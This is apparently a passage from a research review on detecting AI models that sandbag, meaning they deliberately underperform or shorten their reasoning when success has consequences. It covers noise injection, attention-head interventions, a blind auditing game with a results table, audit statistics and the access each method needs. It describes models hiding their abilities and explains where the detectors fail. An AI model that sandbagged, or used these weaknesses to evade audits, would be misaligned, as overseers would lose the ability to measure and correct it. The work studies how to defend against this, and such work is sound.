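In the Mistral Large test, the prompt told the model to do its best, and the model then found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. Most of the other models were told to fail. The Mistral result is therefore closer to the case an auditor cares about, but it comes from one measurement.

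The ratio exaggerates the contrast. A model that scores 90% when trying can't exceed a ratio of 1.11, but if it deliberately scores 45%, returning to normal doubles its score. Taking the best of about 500 results also raises the ratio by chance. A model that can only guess on 100 four-option questions averages 25 correct, but the best of 500 independent sets of guesses would have about 38, a ratio of 1.5. Noisy copies of one model don't guess independently, so the real effect is smaller. Still, an auditor needs to see the ratios of honest models with equally low starting scores.

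The method worked much less well on models trained to hide their ability by imitating weaker ones. In a later study at the UK AI Security Institute, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where such models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't.

### Switching off attention heads

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tests a targeted change instead of random damage. The researchers asked four open models the same 400 questions under two conditions, one with instructions to answer correctly and the other with instructions and an incentive to fail. Just before each answer, they recorded the output of every attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. They then measured which heads' outputs varied together across questions.

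Attention heads that formed a group under honest instructions were less tightly linked when the model was sandbagging. This held for all four models and all four ways of defining the groups. The share of possible links that were present fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24 points.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, even when the random heads came from the same layers. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a related method that overwrites selected internal values with ones from an honest reference and recovers as much ability as retraining the model does.

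Both methods need an example of the model being honest. In an experiment, the researcher writes the honest prompt and knows that it works, but an auditor who suspects an agent of holding back may have no example that she can be sure is honest. The tests also used models that were instructed or trained to fail, and they measured wrong answers rather than short reasoning.

### A blind test of the detectors

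The experiments above let researchers develop a detector on models they already knew to be sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it was allowed to train the models.

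The sandbagging models did worse unless the input contained a hidden trigger, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The table shows the blue team's overall estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
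| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

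Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to perform better and mistook its normal weaknesses for signs of sandbagging. Prompting was no better, since even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. The one used here to distinguish honest from deceptive statements gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But double negatives also produced high readings, and the blue team didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it.

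Training on a single correct demonstration of a task was the most effective way to detect sandbagging. It raised Cedar's performance above the level that its trigger unlocked. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. Such gains can overstate how much a model was holding back, because Oak's own trigger released only 13 points. Honest models also improved, and Baobab gained 10 points on graduate science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

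The main limitation is that the red team trained its models directly to sandbag. The models didn't have to work out in their reasoning whether to fail, so there was no plan for a monitor to read. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning trace, or might resist retraining better than these did. Another limitation is that both sandbagging models came from the same base model.

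A demonstration of careful work might lead an agent that thinks too little to reason for longer, whether it was avoiding success or had merely learned to save tokens. The auditor therefore couldn't infer the cause from the improvement. Demonstrations are also hardest to write for open-ended work, where stopping early is hardest to notice.

### A worked audit

The agent from the earlier example avoids a consequence of success. In this illustration, it writes about 3,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time when doing well has no consequence, and writes about 1,600 tokens and is right 50% of the time when it does. An auditor who doesn't know this prepares two sets of problems matched for difficulty. She labels one set with a statement that a high score will lead to retraining, and the other with a statement of the same length and tone that nothing depends on the score.

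To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, she needs

n = [1.96·√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84·√(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

problems per label, where 0.6 is the average of the two accuracies. A gap between 70% and 60% would take about 356.

If the agent keeps no memory between attempts, the auditor can use the same problems under both labels. Suppose the agent solves 25% of them only under the neutral label and 5% only under the other. The gap is again 20 points, and about 57 problems are enough to detect it.

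Next she equalizes the token budgets, making every attempt run to 3,000 tokens under both labels. Three agents that look the same at first would then give different results:

| Agent | Neutral / consequence, own budgets | Neutral / consequence, 3,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Stops early when success has a consequence | 70% / 50% | 70% / 70% |
| Thinks as long, but gives wrong answers | 70% / 50% | 70% / 50% |
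| Does some of both | 70% / 50% | 70% / 60% |

If the gap closes, effort explains it; otherwise, something else must contribute. She can also test this in the other direction by stopping every attempt at 1,600 tokens. If effort is the whole explanation, the neutral attempts should also fall to about 50%, although a trace cut off partway may do worse than one the agent planned to keep short.

Showing that a gap has closed takes more problems than finding it. With 93 problems per label and 70% accuracy on both labels, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −13 to +13 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 650 problems per label.

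A closed gap also doesn't show why the label shortened the agent's thinking. The word "retraining" might have this effect by itself, through some association learned in training. The auditor can test this with a second label that says a low score, rather than a high one, leads to retraining. An agent that responds to the word will think less under both labels, while one that is trying to avoid retraining will think less only when a high score leads to it.

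Tice and colleagues used a reversed note of this kind as their control for Mistral Large. Haroen and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without a note in their sandbagging test. They told Kimi in the note that it had answered 10 questions correctly, that models with more than 10 correct answers would have their sabotage abilities removed, and that it needed to score low on the current question to stay deployed. Telling Kimi that it needed to score low comes close to an instruction, so the comparison can't show whether Kimi was responding to the consequence or obeying. An agent will also look honest if it doubts the auditor's label, as Kimi often doubted the note.

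### False alarms

Unrelated text in a prompt can lower accuracy by about 20 points, even when the prompt mentions no consequences. When Rodionov and colleagues put a Shakespeare extract before graduate science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711 and its accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemma's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 52.8% when they put two unrelated olympiad problems in one prompt. Even a short label could have some effect, since 128 tokens of irrelevant text raised the share of nearly finished reasoning traces that ended within the next 64 tokens from 21% to 26%. An auditor who compares a long agent session with a clean test prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of unrelated text.

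Training under a token cap can lead an auditor into a different error. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) says that a model can extrapolate if it does better with a larger budget than with the one it had in training. The tightly capped models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained mostly couldn't extrapolate, so their budget curves would be flat, and an auditor could mistake this for a lack of ability. If she instead compared one of these models with its more accurate version from before the capped training, she could suspect it of hiding something. The label test helps here, because a habit learned from a cap should shorten reasoning under every label.

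Some models get worse when an auditor makes them continue reasoning. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by imitating its own successful traces lost accuracy steadily as the researchers added more continuations. A version trained so that each stretch of reasoning made progress did better with two, four or six continuations, but its accuracy dipped at eight. The effect of forcing a model to continue therefore depends on how the developer trained it as well as on what it knows.

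Auditors need a baseline from the same task to interpret trace length by itself. In Wang's analysis, failed traces were much longer than successful ones on the visual puzzles, but not consistently longer on the relational task, so a short failed trace isn't unusual on every task.

### What the auditor needs access to

| Method | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Comparing labels | Control of the prompt, the answers and token counts |
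| Below-chance scores and answer positions | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Inferring a budget from actions | The agent's actions, and a good guess at how it plans |
| Budget curves | Token limits for a rough version, or the ability to edit the trace for exact budgets |
| TRACE | Full traces, forced answers, the reward and an earlier version of the model |
| Re-FORC | Full traces and forced answers, plus the model's internals for the add-on |
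| Noise injection | Permission to alter the weights, without reading them |
| Probes, attention heads and grafting | Internal activity, and the ability to change it for the last two |
| Training on a demonstration | Permission to train the model, and one correct solution |

Most of the stronger methods need more access than a paying customer gets. As Sun and colleagues point out, many providers charge for reasoning that they don't show. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) tries to get around this by extracting approximate traces from closed frontier models and comparing their length and how much a standard program can compress them. These traces may be good enough to compare reasoning styles, but they are weaker evidence in an audit, which has to establish what the agent did on one particular run.

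Developers now publish some relevant results, but usually as averages. OpenAI has reported how monitorability changes with effort, and Anthropic described its change to Claude Code's default effort after customers had complained. Outside researchers can add rough budget curves, even for commercial services, which *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* included alongside open models. Taylor and colleagues released their sandbagging models and a selection of transcripts so that others can test detectors on them.

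An outside evaluator with ordinary access can find out whether a label about consequences changes an agent's accuracy and token count. But to equalize the token budgets exactly, she needs the developer to let her end or extend the agent's reasoning.
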